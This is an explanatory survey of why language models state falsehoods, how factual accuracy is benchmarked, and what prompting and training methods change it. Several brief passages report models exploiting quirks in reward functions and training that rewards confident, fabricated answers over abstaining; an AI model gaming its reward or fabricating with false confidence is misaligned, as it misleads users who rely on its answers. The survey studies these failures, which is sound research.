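# Making language models more factually accurate without estimating their uncertainty

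## Why language models state false things, and what these methods change

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing (pretraining), then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). The finished model writes fluently about almost anything, but some of what it writes is wrong. A factual error is a false statement that a model makes about the world. The more common term, "hallucination", also covers several other failings.

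One way to deal with a language model's false statements is to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, then show that estimate or act on it. Other methods don't use an estimate. Some put instructions in the prompt (the text a model receives before it answers). Others generate several answers and compare them, or retrain the model on answers chosen for accuracy. How much any of these methods can help depends on what causes the errors.

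### Truth, honesty and faithfulness

A statement is true if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) applied this old distinction to AI systems in *Truthful AI*. They preferred truth as the standard because a checker can compare a statement with the facts without first settling what it means for a program to believe something. They also warned that a system rewarded for stating a falsehood can pass every honesty check by coming to believe that falsehood.

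Accuracy and honesty also diverge when measured. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave each model a prompt that supplied a reason to misstate some fact. They then asked about the same fact neutrally several times and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They measured accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth, and counted the answer to the first prompt as a lie if it contradicted the belief. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the honesty figures may be out of date, but the distinction still holds in principle, because a model can misstate a fact it gets right when asked neutrally, or give the same wrong answer to both kinds of prompt.

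Faithfulness is agreement with a document that the user supplied. If a company report gives the wrong founding date, a summary that repeats the date is faithful but false. In the usual vocabulary, given in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), "intrinsic" hallucinations contradict the source material and "extrinsic" ones are fabrications that nobody can verify. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or documents, so only the truth of its answers matters.

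### How pretraining produces errors

During pretraining, a model learns to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training tries to minimize a loss, which is low when the model gave high probability to the text that actually followed. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how this can lead to false statements, using a model that answers "idk, probably Paris?" nearly every time it is asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The model would be right, but its loss would be huge whenever the training text worded the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and many places, even Antarctica, would have a lower loss, but an answer sampled from it would sometimes name the wrong place.

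*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of intuition into a proof. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already shown that good text predictors should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper extends the argument to include prompts and the option of replying "I don't know".

The proof grants the model training data with no falsehoods in it at all. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then consider what looks like an easier job, binary classification: given one text, decide whether it is valid. The test for this job takes half its examples from the training data, all valid, and half at random from the errors. Any language model can do the job after a fashion. Call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and call it an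 error otherwise. The theorem ties the two jobs together:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can fail in two ways, and each means that the model generates errors. If the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. This is more than twice the error's weight in the test, 1/(2|E|), which explains the factor of two. The classifier can also reject valid texts because the model gave them low probability. This case depends on δ, which measures how far the total probability that the model gives to its high-probability texts is from their actual share of the training data. If δ is small, the total for the low-probability texts must also be close to their share. The valid texts among these can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, since each gets at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors.

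Pretraining keeps the mismatch δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny even with "I don't know" counted as valid. If the date never appeared in training, no classifier can tell it from the others, so the misclassification rate approaches one half and the bound approaches an error rate of 100%. A second theorem covers facts that the training data states exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Capitals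 of countries, by contrast, appear very often in training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

Rare facts are only one source of error. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten trials. It receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word and counted one D. Fabricated references are harder for the theory to explain. In a later, peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that publications usually get several mentions online, so facts that appear only once cannot explain why models invent so many references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

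### Why the errors survive later training

None of this makes errors inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered questions from a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never err. It would predict text poorly, but post-training can move a model away from pure prediction.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of errors to grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with even a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, so guessing always scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave a little. Developers use such scores to choose among models. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating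 the deduction in the question, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a known threshold.

The 2026 paper tests the claim about incentives with a simple procedure for reducing errors. A model answers each of 4,326 factual questions twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, right answers fell from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, right answers fell from 49% to 42%, and wrong answers from 44% to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the procedure for both models.

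Human raters may also encourage false statements. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human preferences rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct, and when the reward favours length and confidence, the model increasingly gives detailed but fabricated answers.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) published a direct rebuttal, *Incentives or Ontology?*. They blame the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They argue that it continues patterns of words without any contact with the world those words describe, and fills gaps with plausible fiction wherever its data are sparse. They object to calling its errors "guesses" because the word implies that it could decline to answer, when it must always output something. They accept that a model may learn to write "I don't know", but only as another verbal pattern, with no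 inner basis for deciding when the phrase is appropriate. Their remedy is an external module that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

That result is good evidence for outside checking, but weak evidence that nothing inside the model could help. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 count against that stronger claim. Without any outside source, discarding answers when two of them disagreed removed about two thirds of each model's errors and about one seventh of its right answers, so a model's outputs carry some information about which of them are wrong. The two positions are also closer than the papers' titles suggest, since the pretraining theorem already implies that a pure text predictor will err.

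*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a narrower but more serious criticism, which is that the theory names two causes, a model that cannot retrieve a fact and a model that training has rewarded for never abstaining, without separating them in an experiment. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict how many errors a change in grading would remove. Alongside the statistical account, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. That proof still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

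### Missing knowledge and failed recall

When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It probably had not learned the date. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a different case. The small model Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt opened with a request for factual answers.

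Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as known if a model produced it in all six attempts, and as missing if it produced it in none. Altered prompts led three small models to answer wrongly in 4% to 24% of cases on questions they had reliably answered. The researchers then added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on model and setting, but at most 3.2% of the errors on missing facts. They attribute even those few corrections to facts they had mislabelled as missing.

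In larger models, a greater share of factual errors seems to come from failing to recall facts the model has encoded. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and counted the fact as encoded if the model usually completed it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when answering without reasoning first. Reasoning first let such models recover 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, compared with 5–20%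 of the facts they had not encoded.

Part of the gap comes from the tests, because the test for encoding is more lenient than the test for knowledge. Wikipedia also favours fairly prominent facts, so the result is little evidence about obscure ones, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. But the result does limit what can be gained from elicitation, meaning any change in how one draws an answer out of a model. Better elicitation can correct only the errors a model makes despite knowing the fact. If the model lacks the fact, someone has to supply it or the model has to abstain.

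### Sampling and the main kinds of training

A model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and software picks one. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how spread out these probabilities are. At 1, the software uses the probabilities as the model learned them. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and near zero the software picks the most likely token every time.

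Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's probabilities. Developers collect prompts with answers worth imitating and train the model to make each token of those answers more likely. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, on a smaller and better-chosen set of texts. This loss can train the model to imitate an answer, but it can't directly mark an answer as bad.

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and scores them with a reward function. Tian and colleagues give the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is:

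maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. On average it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, weighted by β. Without this penalty, a model tends to exploit quirks in the reward function, earning high reward without behaving as intended.

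Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal by a simpler road. It needs preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, with a label saying that y⁺ is better. Its loss is:

−average of log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely the better answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the worse answer. The function σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that the better answer is preferred. At the start of training, neither answer's probability has changed, so σ gives one half and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it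 can fall even while both answers become less likely. Truth affects the loss only through the labels that a person or a program gives the pairs.

### Where the family ends

Some methods don't measure confidence at any stage. One is to put an instruction in the prompt. Another is a version of DPO that Tian and colleagues tried, in which a program splits each answer into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and marks the answer with the larger share of claims supported by Wikipedia as preferred.

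The second version uses confidence only to build the training data. The program turns each atomic claim in a response into a question and draws 20 answers from a model. The model's confidence in the claim is the share of those answers that fall into the largest group of matching answers. In each pair of responses, the one whose claims have the higher average confidence becomes the preferred one. After training, users sample from the model as usual, without computing a confidence score.

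A system falls outside this family of methods if it calculates such a share for a user's own question and either shows it or withholds the answer when the share is low. That system relies on an explicit uncertainty estimate, which is a number or phrase, computed or reported when the model is used, that indicates how likely an answer is to be right. Majority voting, which samples several answers and returns the most frequent, belongs to the family as long as the count is used only to choose the answer.

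Whether to include the version that discards its confidence scores is disputed. To the user, it looks and costs the same as any other model, which is a reason to include it. But its training signal is an uncertainty estimate and has the same weakness as other such estimates. If a model repeats the same mistake 18 times out of 20, the label favours the mistake. The version still belongs to this family of methods because the definition of an explicit uncertainty estimate concerns only what happens when the model is used. However, its successes are poor evidence that developers can do without estimating uncertainty altogether.

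## Measuring factual accuracy

A method for reducing factual errors has worked if the model makes fewer false statements and remains about as useful. Usefulness has to be measured separately, because a model can make fewer errors by recalling more facts, declining more questions, or putting less into each answer. A single percentage doesn't show which of these happened.

### Short answers

Names, dates and numbers are the easiest answers to score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions with such answers, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then reworded or dropped any that were ambiguous or too easy. Models take the test closed-book, with a prompt to answer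 only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

A second model, the grader, compares each reply with a reference answer and assigns it to one of four classes. One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but too coarse, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it can't be certain without checking a table, the grader marks the question as not attempted (an abstention).

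Three measures follow from the counts of correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not-attempted (a) replies:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100, and each wrong answer cancels a right one.

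The table gives results for four models at the test's launch in 2025. The remaining entries follow from each model's published figures and are rounded.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |

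GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy of the models tested. Yet GPT-5 had a lower net score than Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that gave fewer than half as many right answers but fewer than half as many wrong ones.

Whether Haiku was the more reliable of the two depends on how much harm an error does. The net score adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses k points instead, the threshold rises to k/(k + 1), which is 75% when k is 3. Under the net score, even a model that refused every question would have come fourth among the 36 models in the launch results, with a score of 0, although every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

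### Why the measures rank models differently

In October 2026 the company released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest setting. The difference between the two figures is the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that are not correct, including partial and not-attempted answers. These replies make up 21% of the total, so the rate is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. Since both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

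Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. The three best net scores (67, 65 and 64) are all from settings of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its hallucination rate, its accuracy is then at most about 66%. Carbon therefore fails to answer at least a third of the questions correctly, but it hardly ever gives a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 fails on only a fifth of the questions, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of those.

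If Carbon answered 60% of the questions correctly, it would answer 1.6% wrongly, for a net score of 58 against Fable's 67. With three points deducted for each wrong answer, Carbon would score 55 and Fable 43. A user who can't check the answers has good reason to prefer Carbon, though one who checks them all anyway loses little by using Fable.

Artificial Analysis uses another combination in its overall Intelligence Index, giving accuracy a weight of 10% and 100% minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, Carbon would beat Fable 5.2 if Carbon's accuracy were above about 53%. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon at its high setting ranked first on this part of the index when it came out, but Fable 5.2 had not yet been released.

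Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B is third on the current leaderboard at 8%. Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the test. A model that declines to answer almost every question will score well on this measure, however little it knows.

The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25 has a hallucination rate of 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 25 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If a method turns 20 of the abstentions into correct answers, the model makes no new errors, but its rate rises to 83%, because the same 25 wrong answers are now divided by 30 instead of 50. Anyone testing a method should therefore also report wrong answers as a share of all questions.

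Two checks suggest that the test is sound. Part of the question set is public, so a developer could train a model on it, but across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by 0.2 points on average. Jackson and colleagues also ran a sample of models ten times each and found that the overall score barely changed. Individual answers may still have changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

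### TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and FACTS

Much of the research on reducing factual errors predates AA-Omniscience and most often uses TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021. It has 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model of the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models tended to do worse, apparently because they had learned the misconceptions better.

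TruthfulQA is now a poor way to judge a method. "I have no comment" counts as a truthful answer, so a model that gives it every time gets a perfect score unless the tester also measures how informative the answers are. The questions have been public for five years, so their answers may be in the training data of newer models. In 2025 Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules about the wording of the options could pick the right answer in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time, without using the question. And since the questions target widespread misconceptions, a gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a method improves accuracy on rare facts, which are a major source of errors.

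SimpleQA, from OpenAI, avoids most of this by asking for obscure facts with one undisputed answer. It has 4,326 questions, and its writers kept only those that 2024 models got wrong. It is now too easy for models with web search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% with search, while about 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are faulty. SimpleQA remains useful as a closed-book test. For SimpleQA Verified (2025), Google researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing near-duplicates, unreliable answers and an excess of questions on a few topics. A two-point gain on the original may come only from fitting its quirks, so the cleaner set is better for measuring small effects.

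Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, released in December 2025, combines four tests: closed-book questions, questions that need a web search, questions about images, and answers that must be based on a supplied document. No model averaged 70% or more at launch. For methods that don't estimate uncertainty, the separate scores are more informative than the average because they show which ability improved. Fine-tuning a model to recall facts should raise its closed-book score. If only the document score rises, the model has become more faithful to supplied text but doesn't recall more facts.

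### Long answers

A paragraph can be mostly right and still contain a serious error. The usual solution is to split the paragraph into atomic claims. "Marie Curie, a Polish-born physicist, won two Nobel Prizes" contains at least three: that she was born in Poland, that she was a physicist and that she won two Nobel Prizes.

Min and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as FActScore. They asked models for biographies, had a program split each one into claims that each state one fact, and checked every claim against the person's Wikipedia article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic checker. Its overall scores came within about two percentage points of the human ones. The method works best for people with thorough Wikipedia articles, because a true claim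 can count as an error if the article doesn't mention it.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. Their evaluator, SAFE, first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. A model then writes five search queries in turn, reading the results of each before writing the next, and decides whether the results support the claim. Checking an answer this way cost about 19 cents. SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 claims. When the researchers carefully reviewed 100 of the disagreements, they judged SAFE correct in 76.

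Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the snippets that a search engine returns. If the evidence is in a table or footnote deep inside a document, SAFE may reject a true claim, and an ambiguous snippet may lead it to accept a false one. Their own judge opens the pages and PDF files, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and keeps searching until a model rates the evidence as sufficient or five rounds have passed. If the claim is still undecided, the judge passes it to a model that searches the web by itself.

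To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed on whether a source supported a claim 92.5% of the time. The new judge matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The new judge cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. However, its lead over SAFE amounts to only about seven claims, and the sample covered just one subject area.

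Errors by the judge make a method look weaker than it is. If e is the true share of false claims, m the share of false claims that the judge misses, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects, then:

measured error rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

The measured change is therefore the real change in e multiplied by (1 − m − f). If m and f are both 12%, a real fall from 30% to 20% is measured as a fall from 35% to 27%. This holds only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake before and after. A method that changes a model's style may also change how often the judge is fooled, which can make the measured effect too large.

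### Recording detail

Shorter answers tend to score higher when accuracy is measured as the share of claims that are supported. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores 90%, while an answer with 34 true claims and six false ones scores 85%, although its reader learns far more. Training a model for accuracy can push it towards shorter answers, so evaluations need to report the number of claims beside the percentage.

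Wei and colleagues combined the two in a measure called F1@K. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer, N the number of unsupported ones, and K the number of supported claims that a reader would want. Then:

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K set to 64, the short answer scores 0.24 and the long one 0.65. This result depends largely on the choice of K. For a reader who wanted only nine facts, K would be 9, and the short answer would score 0.95 and the long one 0.92. A model can also raise its recall with claims that are true but trivial. Reporting the numbers of supported and unsupported claims separately is safer and leaves the trade-off to the reader.

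In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues instead judge five randomly chosen claims from each answer, and argue that this keeps models comparable even if some write less. Sampling does give every answer similar weight and limits the number of claims to check. But a model that makes only a few safe claims still gets a better score than one that attempts a full answer, so sampling doesn't replace a measure of detail.

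A model can make more unsupported claims even when they are a smaller share of its total. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered legal questions with more reasoning effort, the share of unsupported claims fell slightly, from 46.2% to 44.8%. But the number of claims available for judging rose from 1,184 to 1,454, so the number of unsupported claims rose by about a hundred.

The error rate also depends on whether claims or whole answers are counted. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 (the report a developer publishes alongside a new model), OpenAI compared GPT-5-thinking with its predecessor o3 in both ways. GPT-5-thinking's error rate per claim was 65% lower, and 78% fewer of its responses contained a major factual error. Such relative figures help in comparing two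 models on the same prompts, but they can't be compared with another developer's figures unless the prompts, the judge and the definition of an error all match.

### Conversations with citations

A model's measured error rate can vary greatly between tests. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 models working without web search made errors in about 1% of claims on LongFact, the set of prompts that accompanies SAFE. On HalluHard, the same family of models had hallucination rates between 65% and 85%.

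HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. The judge counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, is misdescribed or doesn't support the claim. A true statement with a bad citation counts against the model, so HalluHard's rates are not rates of factual error. In programming, a whole response fails if it contains a single invented package, function or argument.

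The best result in the paper was a rate of 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, compared with 60.0% without it. Search lowered GPT-5.2-thinking's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so these figures are mainly useful for showing the pattern of errors. On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of the claims by Opus 4.5 and 51.6% of those by GPT-5.2-thinking. Papers often exist only as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

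In the conversations that required citations, errors became more common with each turn. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, which suggests that the models were building on their own mistakes. In the programming conversations, errors became less common, because the discussion tended to narrow to one function or one bug. A test of only the first reply can miss both effects.

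### The same question on different days

Testing a model only once per question also hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts form families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a family only if it answered every variant correctly in every repeated run. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI.

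Rojas overstates the problem in concluding that the best model still gets about one easy question in thirteen wrong, because the figure refers to whole families of questions. Kelly and colleagues also kept an opening prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, so the set is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Failures of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the exam isn't a test of factual recall.

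The arithmetic still applies to facts. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of being right four times in a row and a 72% chance for sixteen. A method that makes answers more consistent could therefore be valuable even if it hardly changes average accuracy. It could also make a model consistently wrong, so both figures are necessary.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored the replies by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions.

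Closed-book tests rarely catch the kinds of error the chatbots made. Some chatbots gave an old figure or policy as current. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A grader with a single reference answer might well accept such a reply, which lacks only a date or a condition. With only 22 questions, the study can't give a general error rate, but it shows the kinds of mistake researchers should look for in a finished product.

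### Testing a method before and after

A credible test of a method can be small. It needs the original model, the changed model or procedure, and a few hundred to a few thousand questions that were not used to develop the method.

1. Give both versions the same questions with the same prompt and settings. If the prompt is itself the method, change nothing else.
2. Hold out whole topics as well as single questions. A model fine-tuned on biographies should also face questions on, say, medicine or law. Include obscure but real items, because Fan and colleagues found that models decline questions about invented artworks and papers more readily than questions about little-known real ones.
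3. Draw several answers to each question, and record both the average and how often all of them are right.
4. Use a judge that had no role in the method. If a program's verdicts trained the model, the model may have learned to satisfy that program. Have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts from both versions.
5. Count correct, partial, wrong and not-attempted answers separately. For long answers, count supported and unsupported claims.
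6. Put an interval around the difference between the two versions.
7. Run a few tests of other skills, such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, in case the model has become more accurate by getting worse at something else.

Asking for the same fact in several ways adds useful information. In *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, Dickson (2026) says that engineering teams tend to assume a wrong answer means the model lacks the knowledge, and respond with a larger model or a document search. Calderon and colleagues found that the model has often encoded the fact but failed to recall it. A method that corrects the answer to one wording of a question but not to another has improved recall only for the first wording.

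The interval in step 6 should use the fact that both versions answered the same questions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions with one answer each, 90 go from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong. With g for the gains, l for the losses and n for the number of questions:

difference = (g − l) / n

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

Accuracy has risen by 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 6.3. If the two versions had answered different sets of 1,000 questions, with accuracy near 50%, the interval would have run from about −0.4 to 8.4, and the same gain could have been due to chance. When there are several answers per question, averaging them within each question before computing the standard error avoids treating them as independent evidence.

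The two-answer procedure that Kalai and colleagues tried, in which the model abstains if its two answers disagree, shows why step 5 matters. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by ten points but also lowered the share of wrong answers by 19 points. Accuracy alone would show only the loss, yet the net score rose from 43 to 52, and the hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it, fell from 97% to 23%. The model made these gains without learning anything new, by abstaining on about 30% of the questions instead of 1%. About a third of the new abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

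## Instructing a model to be accurate

Any user of a language model can change its prompt, so most practical advice about factual errors consists of instructions, such as telling the model to be truthful, giving it an expert role, or letting it say "I don't know". The measured effects of these instructions vary widely. Warning the model about false information can prevent most errors of one kind, but giving it an expert role does little for accuracy, and asking it to be brief can make it less accurate.

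### What an instruction can change

A model builds up the probability of an answer y to a prompt x token by token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

*Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) describes a hallucination as a false answer that the model gives a higher probability than the true one. An instruction changes the prompt, but not the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it computes these probabilities. Suppose a model gives a popular misconception a probability of 50% and the right answer 30%. Adding an instruction may make the model write more like a textbook than a forum post, and so make the right answer more probable than the misconception. But if the model spreads its probability evenly over every possible date for someone's birthday, no instruction will single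 out the right date unless it contains that date.

An instruction can also change a reply's length, its tone and how readily the model declines to answer, so errors can fall without any gain in recall.

Simhi and colleagues found that an instruction to be factual corrected some of small models' errors on facts they had learned, but almost none on facts they had not. Larger models also fail to use what they have learned. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that models such as GPT-4 complied with illogical medical requests although they had the information needed to reject them. An instruction could help in such cases because the model already has the relevant information.

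### Truthfulness prompts and worked examples

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested several prompts on the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The default prompt was a list of trivia questions with answers. A "helpful" prompt encouraged the model to be truthful, and a "harmful" one did the opposite.

With the helpful prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of questions truthfully, the best score at the time. But only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of a person's. The other 37% that were truthful avoided falsehood by being noncommittal or irrelevant. Changing the prompt significantly affected the share of truthful answers but not the share that were also informative, so the wording made GPT-3 assert less without giving it more right answers.

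The trivia questions in the default prompt are worked examples, which show a model the form an answer should take. Lin and colleagues allowed no examples from TruthfulQA, and suspected that including them would overstate how truthful a model is in real use. A model that has just seen several trick questions with sceptical answers can score well by continuing the pattern. The same problem arises whenever the examples in a prompt closely resemble the test questions.

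### Expert roles

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all advised giving a model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". The role is meant to steer the model towards text an expert would write. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The study used two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%. The second was 300 questions from MMLU-Pro on engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options each. Every model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 1, which gave 4,950 answers per prompt and model on the first set and 7,500 on the second.

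One of the twelve prompts gave the model no role, and eight described it as a world-class expert in a field such as physics, law or history. The other three described it as someone with little knowledge: a layperson "with no special training in this subject", a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant improvement came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. With dozens of comparisons, a result like this could easily occur by chance. All three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the toddler role also lowered GPT-4o's.

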